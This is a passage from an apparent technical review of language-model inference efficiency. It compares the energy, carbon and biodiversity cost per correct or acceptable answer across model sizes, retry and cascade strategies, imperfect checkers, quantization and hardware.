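| 1 | 100 | 50 | 0.20 Wh |
| 2 | 50 | 9 | 0.56 Wh |
| 3 | 41 | 4.5 | 0.91 Wh |

To solve every question, the small model needs 1.1 attempts per easy question and 10 per hard one. That averages 5.6 attempts, or 0.56 Wh, per question, so the large model now uses less energy. In general, the average of 1 ÷ p over a set of questions is greater than 1 ÷ the average p, unless every question is equally hard. If the small model can never solve one of the questions, the retries never end. Large models also have questions they can never solve, but a weaker model usually has more of them, so the simple formula tends to make the weaker model look better than it is.

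The formula is still exact when the model tries each question once and the total energy is divided by the number of right answers. Most benchmark figures for energy per correct answer are calculated this way, so they don't include the energy it would take to answer the questions the model got wrong.

In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 100 attempts at each of 164 programming problems. After many attempts, the unsolved share fell roughly in proportion to the number of attempts raised to the power −0.34, so ten times as many attempts would still leave nearly half of the remaining problems unsolved. If that pattern continues indefinitely, the average number of attempts needed to solve a problem is infinite.

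They also prove that, for independent attempts at problems of unknown difficulty, the best policy is to try each problem once and then return to the unsolved ones in rounds. On school mathematics problems, the 8B model solved 81% in the first round. With the same number of attempts, it solved 34% when it had to finish each problem before starting the next.

Another way to handle questions a model cannot solve is to include the cost of the alternative. For each problem, *Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) divides the price of an attempt by its chance of success, and uses a human expert's fee instead if that is lower. For two-digit addition, the average cost was $0.00005 with Llama 3.1 8B and $0.0007 with Llama 3.1 405B. For graduate-level science questions, it was $18.58 with the 8B model and $10.43 with the 405B. Most of the difference on the science questions must be experts'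 pay, because the models cost very little to run. These figures are prices, not energy use, but they show how an expensive fallback favours the model that needs it less often.

### The energy of checking, and errors that nobody notices

A system can retry a wrong answer only if it can tell that the answer is wrong. Panigrahy and colleagues' agent started again after a visible failure such as a timeout, but never after a wrong answer, because it couldn't detect one. On reasoning tasks, each forced failure added 0.91 to 1.08 times the energy of a successful run, close to the one full run per failure implied by E ÷ p. On tasks with tools, a call that waited for its timeout used up to 4.27 times as much.

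Running a short set of tests on a program takes little energy, but asking another model to judge an answer can take as much as writing it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) treats the cost of counting votes among several answers as negligible, but notes that a separate checking model can add a significant cost. If each check uses energy C, both models' energy per attempt rises by C:

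small model's break-even success rate = large model's success rate × (small model's energy + C) ÷ (large model's energy + C)

Unnoticed errors have a similar effect. Suppose nobody checks the answers, and each wrong one wastes energy W elsewhere, perhaps because someone has to rerun a simulation. The energy per right answer is then (E + (1 − p) × W) ÷ p, which equals (E + W) ÷ p − W. The final W is the same for both models, so the break-even formula above applies with W in place of C.

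| Energy of each check, or wasted by each unnoticed error | Small model's break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.02 Wh | 34% |
| 0.1 Wh | 45% |
| 0.3 Wh | 60% |
| 0.5 Wh | 68% |
| 1 Wh | 76% |

These figures assume that the small model uses 0.1 Wh per attempt, and that the large one uses 0.3 Wh and succeeds 90% of the time. As checking answers or dealing with errors takes more energy, the small model's break-even success rate approaches 90%, and its lower energy use per attempt hardly matters.

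The harm from many errors, such as paying the wrong person, can't sensibly be measured in watt-hours. For actions that can't be undone, Siraj and Barbati set a minimum chance of success on the first attempt. If the minimum is 90%, a model that gets 95% of steps right qualifies only for tasks of up to two steps, and a model that gets 99% right qualifies for up to ten. For longer tasks, they recommend having a person confirm each irreversible action.

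Checkers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, cites a language model that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to mathematics problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. It also cites a stricter checker that, in a test on artificially corrupted answers, accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. The estimates below apply these rates to the two models that tie at an energy ratio of 3, assuming retries until the checker accepts an answer. They exclude the energy used for checking.

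| Model and checker | Energy per accepted right answer | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small (30% success), lenient checker | 0.40 Wh | 48% |
| Large (90% success), lenient checker | 0.40 Wh | 4% |
| Small, strict checker | 0.55 Wh | 7% |
| Large, strict checker | 0.55 Wh | 0.4% |

The models still tie on energy, but with the lenient checker almost half of the small model's accepted answers are wrong. More retries don't help, because each one is another chance to accept a wrong answer. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that any checker that accepts some wrong answers limits the accuracy that retrying can reach.

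Adding more checkers may not help much either. *Checking the Checkers* reports that nine leading models acting as judges were worth only about two independent votes, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

Good checkers would be very valuable because the attempts often include a correct answer. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of all systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a test of command-line work, and found at least one correct solution for 98.9% of tasks.

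### Trying the small model first

An operator can also give each request to the small model once and pass only the failures to the large one. The average energy per request is

small model's energy + small model's failure rate × large model's energy

With 0.1 Wh and 0.3 Wh per attempt and 70% success for the small model, this comes to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.19 Wh. Sending everything to the large model takes 0.3 Wh. If checking is free and perfect, trying the small model first saves energy whenever

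small model's success rate > small model's energy ÷ large model's energy

The threshold is 33% at an energy ratio of 3 and 74% at a ratio of 1.35. It doesn't depend on how often the large model succeeds, because the large model runs at most once either way.

The same test shows when to stop retrying the small model. In the example with 50 easy and 50 hard questions, the small model solves 50% in the first round, well above the threshold of 33%. It would solve only 18% of the remaining questions in a second round, so the operator should send them to the large model after the first. Meir and colleagues also recommend starting with the small model and sending only unsolved problems to the larger one, but they let the small model try in several rounds.

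Checking the small model's answers can use up the energy saving. If each check takes 0.1 Wh, average use rises from 0.19 to 0.29 Wh per request, and the success rate the small model needs to break even rises from 33% to 67%. If each check takes more than 0.2 Wh, trying the small model first can't save energy. If the operator could predict perfectly which requests the small model would fail, it could send those straight to the large model and use 0.16 Wh on average.

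A lenient checker saves about as much energy as a perfect one but lets errors through. With the error rates of 33.6% and 16.2%, the average is still about 0.19 Wh, not counting the energy used for checking. But even if the large model gets 90% of the passed-on requests right, users receive wrong answers to about 13% of requests, compared with 10% from the large model alone. The large model would probably get fewer than 90% right, since the passed-on requests are harder than average.

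Both models also have to be ready to run. If the small model needs its own H100, that processor uses about 120 Wh of static energy every hour just to stay ready. At a saving of 0.11 Wh per request, the service would need about 1,100 requests an hour to offset this. A smaller processor would lower that number.

### One number or two

Trying the small model first uses more energy per right answer than using the small model alone:

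| Method | Energy per request | Requests answered correctly | Energy per right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone, one attempt | 0.10 Wh | 70% | 0.14 Wh |
| Small model first, then the large one | 0.19 Wh | 90–97% | 0.20–0.21 Wh |
| Large model alone, one attempt | 0.30 Wh | 90% | 0.33 Wh |

The accuracy of the combined method depends on how much the models' failures overlap. It is 90% if the small model fails every question that the large one fails, and 97% if the large model correctly answers 90% of the questions that the small model fails.

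The small model alone uses the least energy per right answer, but it leaves 30% of requests without one. Because ranking by this measure can favor a less accurate model, Yang and Armour keep score and energy on separate axes. They look for the efficiency frontier, the set of models that no alternative can beat on score or energy without doing worse on the other. In the table, the large model alone is off the frontier because the combined method is at least as accurate and uses less energy. The small model alone and the combined method are both on it, and the choice between them depends on how much the extra right answers matter.

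The argument for a single number is that energy per request leaves out the consequences of bad answers. In *BIRDS*, a study of how serving language models affects biodiversity, Shi and Ding (2026) divide the damage per request by the average quality of the answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. They argue that small models' poor answers may need retries or human correction. A ratio accounts for those failures automatically and gives a definite ranking, whereas a frontier may leave a dozen models to choose from. Panigrahy and colleagues found that using a ratio can change decisions. TinyLlama used the least energy per task in 8 of the 12 rankings that included it, but the least per successful task in only 2.

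Dividing by a quality score is harder to justify than dividing by a success rate. If a model succeeds half the time, two attempts produce one acceptable answer on average, but two summaries that each score 0.5 don't add up to one good summary. Shi and Ding warn that their results depend on how they judge quality and aren't comparable between kinds of work. They also caution against using environmental measures alone to justify making models worse.

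The ratio's bias towards weak models disappears if the operator first sets a minimum standard. For work where accuracy is critical, Panigrahy and colleagues recommend considering only the models that meet the required success rate, then choosing the one with the lowest energy per success. Siraj and Barbati do the same with a required chance of completion, and for graded work they count an answer as a success only if it reaches a minimum score. In the table, an operator who requires 60% would choose the small model alone, and one who requires 85% would choose the combined method.

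## Carbon per acceptable token within one model family

An operator measuring carbon per token can count only the tokens that meet a minimum standard, while still including the emissions from those that don't. Wu and colleagues did this with FUEL, a method they released in February 2025. They compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 and two sizes of Meta's older Llama 2. The largest model had the smallest footprint when the quality threshold was high and the processor was lightly loaded.

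### How FUEL counts carbon

FUEL's unit is one token from an answer that meets three limits. The answer's quality score must reach a chosen threshold, its first token must arrive within one second, and later tokens must take no more than 200 milliseconds each, a limit meant to match average human reading speed. The footprint is then

carbon per acceptable token = emissions from all tokens ÷ tokens that meet every limit

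Carbon per acceptable token is emissions per token divided by the share of tokens that pass. This has the same form as E ÷ p, energy per attempt divided by success rate, so the same break-even rule applies.

Wu and colleagues calculated total emissions by measuring GPU and CPU power every 200 milliseconds, multiplying the energy used by a carbon intensity of 518 grams per kilowatt-hour, and adding a share of the emissions from making both chips.

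The quality scores come from Skywork, a reward model of the kind developers use to train chatbots. It takes a prompt and an answer and estimates how much people would prefer that answer. The scores have no fixed scale, and average scores in these tests ranged from about −8 to 29.

Each model ran alone on one H100, at 1 to 20 requests per second. The main task was to summarise news articles from the NewsQA collection. Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Arena Hard, a set of difficult prompts from real chatbot users, and on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems.

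### Where the larger models won

Without limits on quality or speed, smaller models always emitted less per token. With those limits, the result on news summaries depended on the quality threshold. At one request per second and a threshold of −5, which nearly every answer passes, smaller Qwen models still emitted less. Above a threshold of 5, the 7B model had the highest emissions of the three. At 15, it emitted more than 1.8 times as much per acceptable token as the 32B model.

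Above four requests per second, the 32B model could no longer meet the latency limits, so the 14B model became the best choice for high quality. The table shows which model had the lowest emissions per acceptable token on news summaries and how far its emissions were below those of the next best model.

| Quality threshold | 1 request per second | 4 per second | 5 per second | 12 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
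| 0 | 7B, by 9% | 7B, by 15% | 7B, by 15% | 7B, by 28% |
| 15 | 32B, by 20% | 32B, by 9% | 14B, by 39% | 14B, by 26% |
| 20 | 32B, by 49% | 32B, by 37% | 14B, by 50% | 14B, by 35% |

At a threshold of 0, the 7B model emitted the least carbon per acceptable token at every request rate. At high thresholds, the 32B model's advantage shrank as traffic grew, even before that model hit the latency limits. The gap between the best model and the runner-up jumps between four and five requests per second because the runner-up changes. Up to four requests per second, the runner-up at high thresholds is another large model. From five onwards, only the 7B is left to compare with the 14B.

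Llama 2 followed the same pattern on news summaries. At a threshold of 10, the 13B model emitted over 20% less than the 7B.

The families gave different results on the other two tasks, Arena Hard and HumanEval. On Arena Hard, Qwen 32B emitted less carbon per acceptable token than Qwen 7B only at thresholds above 15. On HumanEval, raising the threshold gave the larger Qwen models no real advantage. The 14B saved 1–2% at one request per second, and the 7B had the lowest emissions in most other cases. Llama 2 13B emitted less than Llama 2 7B after a slight rise in the threshold on Arena Hard, and on HumanEval it already did so at −15, a very lenient threshold.

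### Applying the break-even rule

The average scores explain most of this. On HumanEval, the three Qwen models averaged 26.8, 27.0 and 28.9, while individual answers typically differed from the average by 10 or 11 points, so the 2-point gap between the smallest and largest models hardly changes how many answers pass. On news summaries, the gap was 4.5 points and the typical spread only about 6, so a high threshold rejected many more of the 7B model's answers than of the 32B's. The Llama 2 models averaged −4.2 and 0.4 on HumanEval, more than twice as far apart as the Qwen models.

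Wu and colleagues give the average and spread of each model's scores, which is enough to estimate pass rates. The estimates below assume that scores follow a bell curve and that good and bad answers are about equally long.

| Task and models | Threshold | Smaller model passes | Larger model passes | Ratio | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, Qwen 7B and 32B | −5 | 99% | 100% | 1.01 | 7B lower |
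| News, Qwen 7B and 32B | 5 | 82% | 97% | 1.18 | Near the crossover |
| News, Qwen 7B and 32B | 15 | 28% | 54% | 1.96 | 7B emits over 1.8 times as much |
| Arena Hard, Qwen 7B and 32B | 15 | 53% | 63% | 1.20 | Near the crossover |
| HumanEval, Qwen 7B and 32B | 20 | 72% | 81% | 1.11 | No saving from 32B |
| News, Llama 2 7B and 13B | 10 | 29% | 40% | 1.37 | 13B over 20% lower |
| HumanEval, Llama 2 7B and 13B | −15 | 80% | 90% | 1.12 | 13B lower |

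On two quite different tasks, the 32B Qwen model began to emit less carbon per acceptable token than the 7B when its estimated pass rate was about 1.2 times as high. The break-even rule implies that it emitted only about 1.2 times as much carbon per token overall. The result at a threshold of 15 implies a slightly lower ratio, about 1.1. For Llama 2, the 13B model's calculated emissions per token are no more than about 1.1 times the 7B's.

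These ratios are small for models that differ so much in size. Verma measured a ratio of about 3 between Qwen3 32B and 8B at equal batch sizes. If the Qwen2.5 models had also differed by a factor of 3, the 32B would have emitted about 1.5 times as much per acceptable token as the 7B at a threshold of 15, because its pass rate was only twice as high.

The small ratio follows from the design of the test. When two models each have a processor to themselves and receive the same number of requests per second,

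energy per request = average power ÷ request rate

Both models receive requests at the same rate, so only their average power can differ. An H100 draws over 100 watts when idle, and the server's CPU adds to that. The 32B model also takes longer over each answer, so more of its requests overlap and share the work of reading the parameters. Both effects lower the ratio of the 32B model's power to the 7B model's. The 7B model's spare capacity doesn't reduce its energy use at this request rate.

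### One processor each

In practice an operator would use that spare capacity. At 12 requests per second, a service would need three H100s for the 32B model, which can handle about four requests per second on each. The 7B model would need only one, since it was still within the limits at that rate. If every H100 drew about the same power, the 32B model would use three times as much energy per request. That matches Verma's ratio and again puts the 32B's footprint at about 1.5 times the 7B's at a threshold of 15.

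The same restriction also hurts the 32B model. Its parameters leave little of one H100's memory for the KV cache, which is probably why it fell behind above four requests per second. A second H100 would relieve the shortage, as it did for OpenAI's 120B model in tests by Chung and colleagues, so the limit of four requests per second shouldn't be treated as a property of the model.

FUEL's result for the 32B model therefore applies to a processor that serves one model, gets little traffic and has no other work. Many small organisations run models this way, and the finding is useful to them because they pay for most of the electricity whichever model they load. The result doesn't apply to a large service that can fill its processors.

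The 14B model's lead depends less on idle capacity. At 12 requests per second, it was close to its limit and still emitted about 26% less than the 7B model at a threshold of 15, though this comparison also depends on how much spare capacity the 7B model had left. At 13 requests per second, the 14B model began to miss the latency limits badly, and the 7B model's lead at a threshold of 0 jumped to 74%.

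### What counts as good enough

The quality threshold is a reward model score, and no score marks the point at which an answer becomes usable. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 11.1 on news summaries and 26.8 on programming problems, so a threshold of 15 rejects most of its summaries and very little of its code. The reward model also doesn't run programs, so a user who needs working code would want tests. Wu and colleagues report that the scores match human preferences well, and they expect their main findings to hold with other measures.

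The 32B model's advantage is largest at thresholds that most answers fail. At a threshold of 15, by the estimates above, the 7B model fails on 72% of its tokens and the 32B model on 46%. At 20, the rates are about 91% and 79%, and few operators would run a service that rejects four answers in five. At 5, which the 32B model passes 97% of the time, the two models' carbon per acceptable token is nearly equal, even when the load favours the larger model.

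A different quality test can also reverse the order of the models. Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose with size, from 74.2% for the 7B to 79.9% for the 14B and 83.3% for the 32B. Their scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 82.0% to 79.2% and 75.9%. The drop may be due more to how the test software read the answers than to weaker arithmetic. Still, if GSM8K were the test of an acceptable answer, the 7B model would emit the least carbon per acceptable token at any load.

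FUEL counts the carbon from failed answers but does not include retries. At a quality threshold of 15, the 7B model fails to produce an acceptable summary much more often than the 32B, so including retries or a stronger fallback model would probably shift the comparison in the 32B's favor.

### Tokens reward length

Counting tokens can make a wordy model look more efficient here too. If two summaries both pass and one is four times as long, the longer one counts as four times as much service, though the reader asked for one summary in each case. Suppose a lightly loaded server draws 300 watts and receives one request per second, so it uses 300 joules per request. A 100-token answer then takes 3 joules per token. If the extra writing barely raises the power, a 150-token answer takes about 2 joules per token.

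Wu and colleagues don't report the length of each model's answers, so some of the larger models' advantage could come from writing more. The 7B model may instead have written the longer summaries, in which case the per-token figures would understate that advantage. Comparing carbon per request would settle whether answer length explains the difference.

The choice of unit also causes trouble when dividing the carbon emissions from training a model among the requests it later serves. In *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint*, Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues warn that the choice of unit, boundary and expected lifetime can change the figure per request by a factor of ten.

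Wu and colleagues also ran each test only once, so a lead of 1% or 5% might not hold if the tests were repeated. They tested no model above 32B. Llama 2 dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, and newer small models perform much better relative to large ones. In later chat tests by Shi and Ding, Qwen3 4B scored 74.7% and Llama 2 70B scored 35.6%.

### Compressed models and older processors

Wu and colleagues also used FUEL to compare two kinds of quantization, AWQ and W8A8. AWQ stores the parameters in 4 bits but does the arithmetic in 16 bits. W8A8 uses 8 bits for both the parameters and the intermediate results.

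AWQ reduced emissions most at low request rates. As traffic grew, it saved less or even increased emissions. Verma's 4-bit model likewise saved less in larger batches. For the 7B Qwen model at one request per second and a threshold of 10, AWQ cut emissions by over 20%. For the 14B model, it saved carbon at a low threshold but not at a high one, because the model's average score on news summaries fell from 14.4 to 12.0. AWQ never saved carbon for the 32B model.

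W8A8 reduced emissions for Qwen at every request rate, by up to 50% for the 14B model on Arena Hard. For the 7B model on news summaries, W8A8 cut emissions by 5% at a threshold of 10, even though it slightly lowered the average score. Chung and colleagues found that another 8-bit format increased energy use in small batches, so the benefit at low traffic may depend on the format and the software.

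Part of the carbon saving comes from score changes that may be due to chance. The 4-bit 7B model's average on news summaries rose by 0.66 points, so more of its tokens counted as acceptable. Its average fell by 1.73 points on Arena Hard and by 0.30 on HumanEval, and it did worse on four of six standard benchmarks. Storing parameters less precisely is unlikely to improve a model's summaries. In a single run, a small shift in scores near the threshold can look like a carbon saving.

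The older and less powerful L40 card had lower emissions than the H100 at low request rates, but higher emissions at high ones. The quality threshold made little difference. Wu and colleagues attribute the L40's advantage to lower power use and lower manufacturing emissions, but their figures imply that nearly all of the advantage must come from lower power use. They estimate that making the H100 and its accompanying processor emits about 73 kg. Spread over five years, that is about 1% of the emissions from drawing 300 watts on their grid.

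The L40 result matters for model size because a lightly loaded 7B model is better run on that card, while the 32B model needs more memory than the card has. Wu and colleagues tested the 7B and 14B models on both the L40 and the H100, but they compared the 7B and 32B models only on the H100. An operator receiving one request per second could move the 7B model to the L40 and widen the gap between it and the 32B model, which had closed when both ran on the H100.

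### Counting requests at full load

BIRDS, Ding's later work with Shi (May 2026), changes most of the choices that favoured the 32B model. Its unit is one completed request.

| | FUEL | BIRDS |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Token from an acceptable answer | Completed request |
| Treatment of quality | Counts answers above a threshold | Divides by the average quality score |
| Traffic | Same request rate for every model | Highest rate that each model can sustain |
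| Processors per model | One | As many as the most efficient set-up needs |
| Electricity | GPU and the server's ordinary processor | GPU, scaled up for data-centre overhead |
| Largest model | 32B | 235B, of which 22B active |
| Runs of each test | One | Three |

Shi and Ding tested models from five families, Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma 4. For each model, they raised the request rate until answers became too slow, then used the highest stable rate. Energy per request is still average power divided by request rate, but each model now has its own rate, so the result accounts for a small model's ability to serve more people per second. A wordy model's extra tokens raise its energy per request, because they slow it down and don't count as extra requests served.

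They express the result as damage to ecosystems, measured in species-years. One species-year is the loss of one species for one year. They divide the damage figure by the quality score to get the quality-normalised biodiversity impact.

In everyday chat, larger models had a higher environmental impact per request and usually gave better answers. When impact was divided by answer quality, many families of dense models scored lowest between 3B and 8B parameters. The smallest models saved electricity but gave answers that were too poor, and the largest improved too little to justify the extra energy. Mixture-of-experts models generally did better than dense models of similar total size, and those with around 30B parameters often had a lower impact per request than smaller dense models.

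The advantage of mixture-of-experts models has limits. Qwen3's 235B version came out worse than some dense models of around 30B because it needs eight H100s to hold its parameters. Gemma 4's 26B version, which activates about 4B parameters per token, often had a higher impact per request than the smaller Gemma 4 E4B, especially with long prompts.

The impact per unit of quality fell steeply as traffic rose, then levelled off near each model's limit. Shi and Ding use this to justify testing at the limit, where any one model is most efficient. But most servers run below it for most of the day, and static power narrows the gap between model sizes when a server is less busy. FUEL therefore describes the low end of the curve, at one request per second, and BIRDS describes the high end, at full load.

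Their results on hardware differ from FUEL's for the same reason. At full load, Qwen3 models from 4B to 32B always had the lowest impact on the H100 and the highest on the L40. A busy H100 draws more power but serves far more requests. The larger models also had to be split across several L40s, which exchange data slowly.

### How the quality score shapes the ranking

Shi and Ding publish quality scores for every model, which show how heavily the ranking depends on the test. For chat, GPT-5.4 judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B, with a win counted as 1 and a tie as a half. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU. In RepoBench, models predict the next line of code in a larger project, and the scores measure either how closely the predicted line resembles the correct one or how often it matches exactly.

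| Qwen3 model | Chat | MMLU-Pro | Code, similarity | Code, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 20.4% | 24.7% | 36.5% | 0.2% |
| 1.7B | 40.5% | 36.8% | 39.6% | 4.6% |
| 4B (later version) | 74.7% | 69.6% | 44.6% | 9.2% |
| 8B | 77.1% | 56.7% | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| 14B | 83.5% | 61.0% | 58.1% | 22.3% |
| 32B | 82.5% | 65.5% | 58.0% | 20.5% |
| 30B, 3B active (later version) | 86.1% | 78.4% | 51.1% | 11.5% |
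| 235B, 22B active (later version) | 92.5% | 83.0% | 66.7% | 34.7% |

Within the family, the chat score rises almost fourfold from 0.6B to 8B, but only by a factor of 1.07 from 8B to 32B, far less than the roughly threefold increase in energy that Verma measured. Llama 3.1's score rises from 50% at 8B, by definition, to 73% at 70B, a factor of 1.46. Delavande and colleagues measured 2.5 times as much energy for the 70B model, so the 8B model again uses less energy per acceptable token than the larger one.

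Comparing answers with those of a fairly weak model leaves little difference between the scores of strong models. Gemma 4's 26B and 31B models scored 92.5% and 92.7%, so even a much better model could have gained only another 7 points. Suppose the judge's preferences worked like chess ratings, where the odds of winning multiply. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the odds are about 3.4 to 1 for Qwen3 8B and 12.3 to 1 for the 235B model. With the 235B model as the reference instead, Qwen3 8B would score about 21% and the 235B model 50%, raising the quality ratio between them from 1.2 to 2.3 for the same answers.

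The 235B would probably still score worse than the 8B at that ratio, because it uses more energy per token than the dense 32B model, which uses about three times as much as the 8B. But closer rankings could reverse. Because the score depends on the choice of reference model, it can't be used to reliably rank models that differ by 20%.

Another problem is that the code scores depend heavily on the measure used. The 0.6B model scores about four-fifths as high as the 8B on similarity, but it produces an exact match only once in 500 attempts, compared with once in 8 for the 8B. Shi and Ding use similarity as the main score, so the 0.6B model loses few points for almost never writing the expected line. Exact matching is too strict, since some different lines would work just as well. Running the code would be a better test than either.

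Whether a larger model is worth its extra energy for summarization seems to depend mostly on how the summaries are scored. Shi and Ding scored summaries of long documents by ROUGE, which counts words and phrases shared with a reference summary. Qwen3 0.6B got 28.1% and the 32B got 33.3%, so by this measure the larger model could justify using only 1.2 times the energy. Shi and Ding caution that ROUGE can give a good summary a low score for being longer or worded differently. In FUEL, the 32B model's news summaries passed a reward model's threshold of 15 twice as often as the 7B model's. The two studies also used different articles and models.

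### A family with two generations in it

The Qwen3 results don't fully isolate the effect of size, because only the 4B model and both mixture-of-experts models are later versions, numbered 2507. This is why the 4B scores 69.6% on MMLU-Pro, ahead of the dense 8B, 14B and 32B. Some of the advantage of mid-sized and mixture-of-experts models in this family comes from newer training. Among the older Qwen3 models, MMLU-Pro scores rise steadily with size, from 24.7% to 65.5%, but the 32B's score is only 1.16 times the 8B's.

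The latency limits also vary with size. In chat, models under 3B had to produce the first token within 250 milliseconds and each later token within 50. For models of 7B and above, the limits were 1,000 and 150 milliseconds. A stricter limit can force a server to use smaller batches, which raises the energy per request, so the smallest models may look worse in BIRDS than they would under equal limits. The 8B and 32B models had the same limits, so this doesn't affect the comparison between them.

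MMLU-Pro scores came from the developers' own reports where these existed, and developers don't all test in the same way. Llama 3.2 3B scored 11.9%, about half the 1B model's score, which probably doesn't reflect their relative abilities. Metering only the GPU could also favour small models, because it misses any fixed energy per request elsewhere in the server.

In everyday chat, the largest dense models still emit more carbon per acceptable token. Qwen3 32B uses about three times as much energy as an 8B model that already scores 77%, so even a perfect score wouldn't offset the extra energy.

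### From species to grams

Comparing the biodiversity damage of models on the same grid is almost the same as comparing their carbon emissions. Electricity used in serving accounted for over 95% of the damage on average, and Shi and Ding calculate that share by multiplying each kilowatt-hour by a fixed factor for the grid, just as a carbon estimate does. If one model uses three times as much energy per request as another, its electricity causes three times the damage and three times the carbon emissions. The remaining few percent of the damage comes mainly from making and transporting the hardware, and could change the models' ranking only when they are nearly tied.

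Carbon emissions and biodiversity damage can rank locations differently, because power stations also harm ecosystems through acid rain, ground-level ozone and water use, which don't rise and fall with carbon. On the average US grid, global warming made up 89.1% of the damage counted over 100 years but only 71.1% over 20 years, because other pollutants do their harm sooner. Among the places that Shi and Ding compared, Norway had the lowest carbon intensity, the United Kingdom used the least water per kilowatt-hour, and France did the least damage to biodiversity overall. By this estimate, moving a model from France to Norway would lower its carbon emissions but increase its damage to biodiversity.

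## Energy per correct answer across 86 models at full load

Wu and colleagues tested two model families, and Shi and Ding tested five. In an October 2026 study, Yang and Armour tested eleven, running 86 publicly downloadable models with 0.8B to 400B parameters at full load. Models with similar scores often differed more than tenfold in energy use, and answer length predicted energy use better than model size did.

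### How the test worked

Each model answered seven sets of questions on instruction following, general knowledge, graduate-level science, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Programs scored the answers by fixed rules, so the results don't depend on ratings from another model. Many of the models have a reasoning mode, in which they write out long intermediate steps before answering. Yang and Armour count each mode as a separate configuration, which makes 134 in all.

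Each model ran on the smallest of three machines that could hold it: a desktop graphics card with 32 GB of memory (the RTX 5090), a workstation card with 96 GB (the RTX PRO 6000) or a server with eight H100s. Each machine had more requests waiting than it would accept at once, which kept the batch full. The measurements exclude the start and end of each run, when the batch was filling or emptying. The energy figures come from running the benchmark questions, so they include the energy a wordy model uses to generate its extra words.

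The researchers metered only the graphics processors. On the GH200, one of three further machines, they also metered the whole module, including the ordinary processor and its memory. This raised the total by about an eighth and added a nearly constant 77 watts, so metering more of the hardware would probably raise most models' figures by similar proportions. The measurements still exclude cooling and the host computers around the graphics cards. The study also excludes closed models, which outsiders can't meter, and open models above 400B parameters, which exceeded the researchers' budget, so the results don't cover the strongest commercial services.

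### Most models had a better alternative

For the main comparison, Yang and Armour plotted 82 configurations by average score and energy, with a separate efficiency frontier for each machine. Of these, 21 were on a frontier, and each of the other 61 had at least one alternative on the same machine that scored at least as well with less energy. The median configuration off the frontier used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy as the lowest-energy of these alternatives, depending on the machine, and the worst used 27 times as much.

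Chance doesn't explain much of this. When the researchers varied the scores and energy readings 2,000 times within their likely errors, 18 of the 21 models on the frontier stayed there in at least 85% of the trials.

On the RTX PRO 6000, IBM's Granite 4.2 30B with reasoning switched on scored 77.6 and used 1,307 Wh. Google's Gemma 4 26B with reasoning off scored 79.5 and used 49 Wh. These are typical figures for one pass through a whole set of questions, not for one answer. The two models have similar total sizes, but Granite is dense, while Gemma is a mixture-of-experts model with about 4B active parameters.

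Two known effects explain most of the 27-fold gap. Reasoning mode multiplied energy by 3.7 on average in the same study. Chung and colleagues found that a dense 32B Qwen3 model used 3.56 times as much energy per token as a 30B mixture-of-experts model. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 13. The remaining factor of two could come from Granite writing longer answers in reasoning mode than most models do. The comparison is a good reason to check alternatives before choosing a model, but it provides little evidence about the effect of model size.

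On all three machines, the highest-scoring configuration used reasoning. But on each machine, a model with reasoning off scored within five points of it using a sixth to a quarter of the energy. These models were Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5 122B (10B active parameters). Only 6 of the 42 reasoning configurations were on a frontier, compared with 15 of the 40 others.

### Size is a weak guide across mixed models

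Energy correlated more strongly with the number of tokens written than with active parameters. The rank correlation was 0.70 to 0.79 for tokens written and 0.28 to 0.52, depending on the machine, for active parameters. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings match exactly and 0 if they are unrelated.

Size could still have a substantial effect when other things are equal, despite its weak link with energy here, because these rankings mix developers, generations and reasoning modes. Excluding the highest and lowest tenth of values, the number of tokens written varied 6- to 14-fold between configurations, and energy per token varied 3- to 10-fold. Much of the variation in length comes from the difference between reasoning and other configurations. Within either group, length and energy per token mattered about equally. Each machine also ran only a limited range of model sizes, which lowers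 the correlation further.

Counting tokens isn't a safe substitute for metering either, since it put 18–24% of pairs in the wrong order. When Yang and Armour redrew the frontiers using tokens instead of energy, only 10 of the 25 models on the energy frontiers remained. The token count favoured Qwen3 235B, which generates few tokens but uses about 3 joules on each, and dropped Gemma 4 26B, which generates many tokens at low energy per token.

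### What a correct answer takes

Competition mathematics shows the widest range. The questions come from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students.

| AIME configurations included | Lowest energy per correct answer | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.54 Wh | 815 Wh |
| At least 5% correct | 0.54 Wh | 50 Wh |
| At least 80% correct | 1.5 Wh | 50 Wh |

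The 815 Wh figure is high mainly because of failures, since the energy of a model that almost never succeeds is divided by a number close to zero. Failures hardly matter in the bottom row, where success rates between 80% and 100% differ by a factor of 1.25 at most, so nearly all of the 33-fold spread comes from energy per attempt. At the grid carbon intensity Wu and colleagues used, 518 grams per kilowatt-hour, that range is about 0.8 to 26 grams of CO2-equivalent per correct answer.

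OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b used 1.5 Wh per correct answer at medium reasoning effort on the RTX PRO 6000. GLM-4.7, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, used 50 Wh with reasoning on and eight H100s. Model size contributes to the gap, since GLM-4.7 uses 32B parameters per token and gpt-oss-120b uses 5.1B, but the hardware also contributes. When the same models ran on four different machines with room for 96 GB, their energy use varied about fourfold at most. Hardware alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 33-fold difference, though the study can't show how much of it is due to the models.

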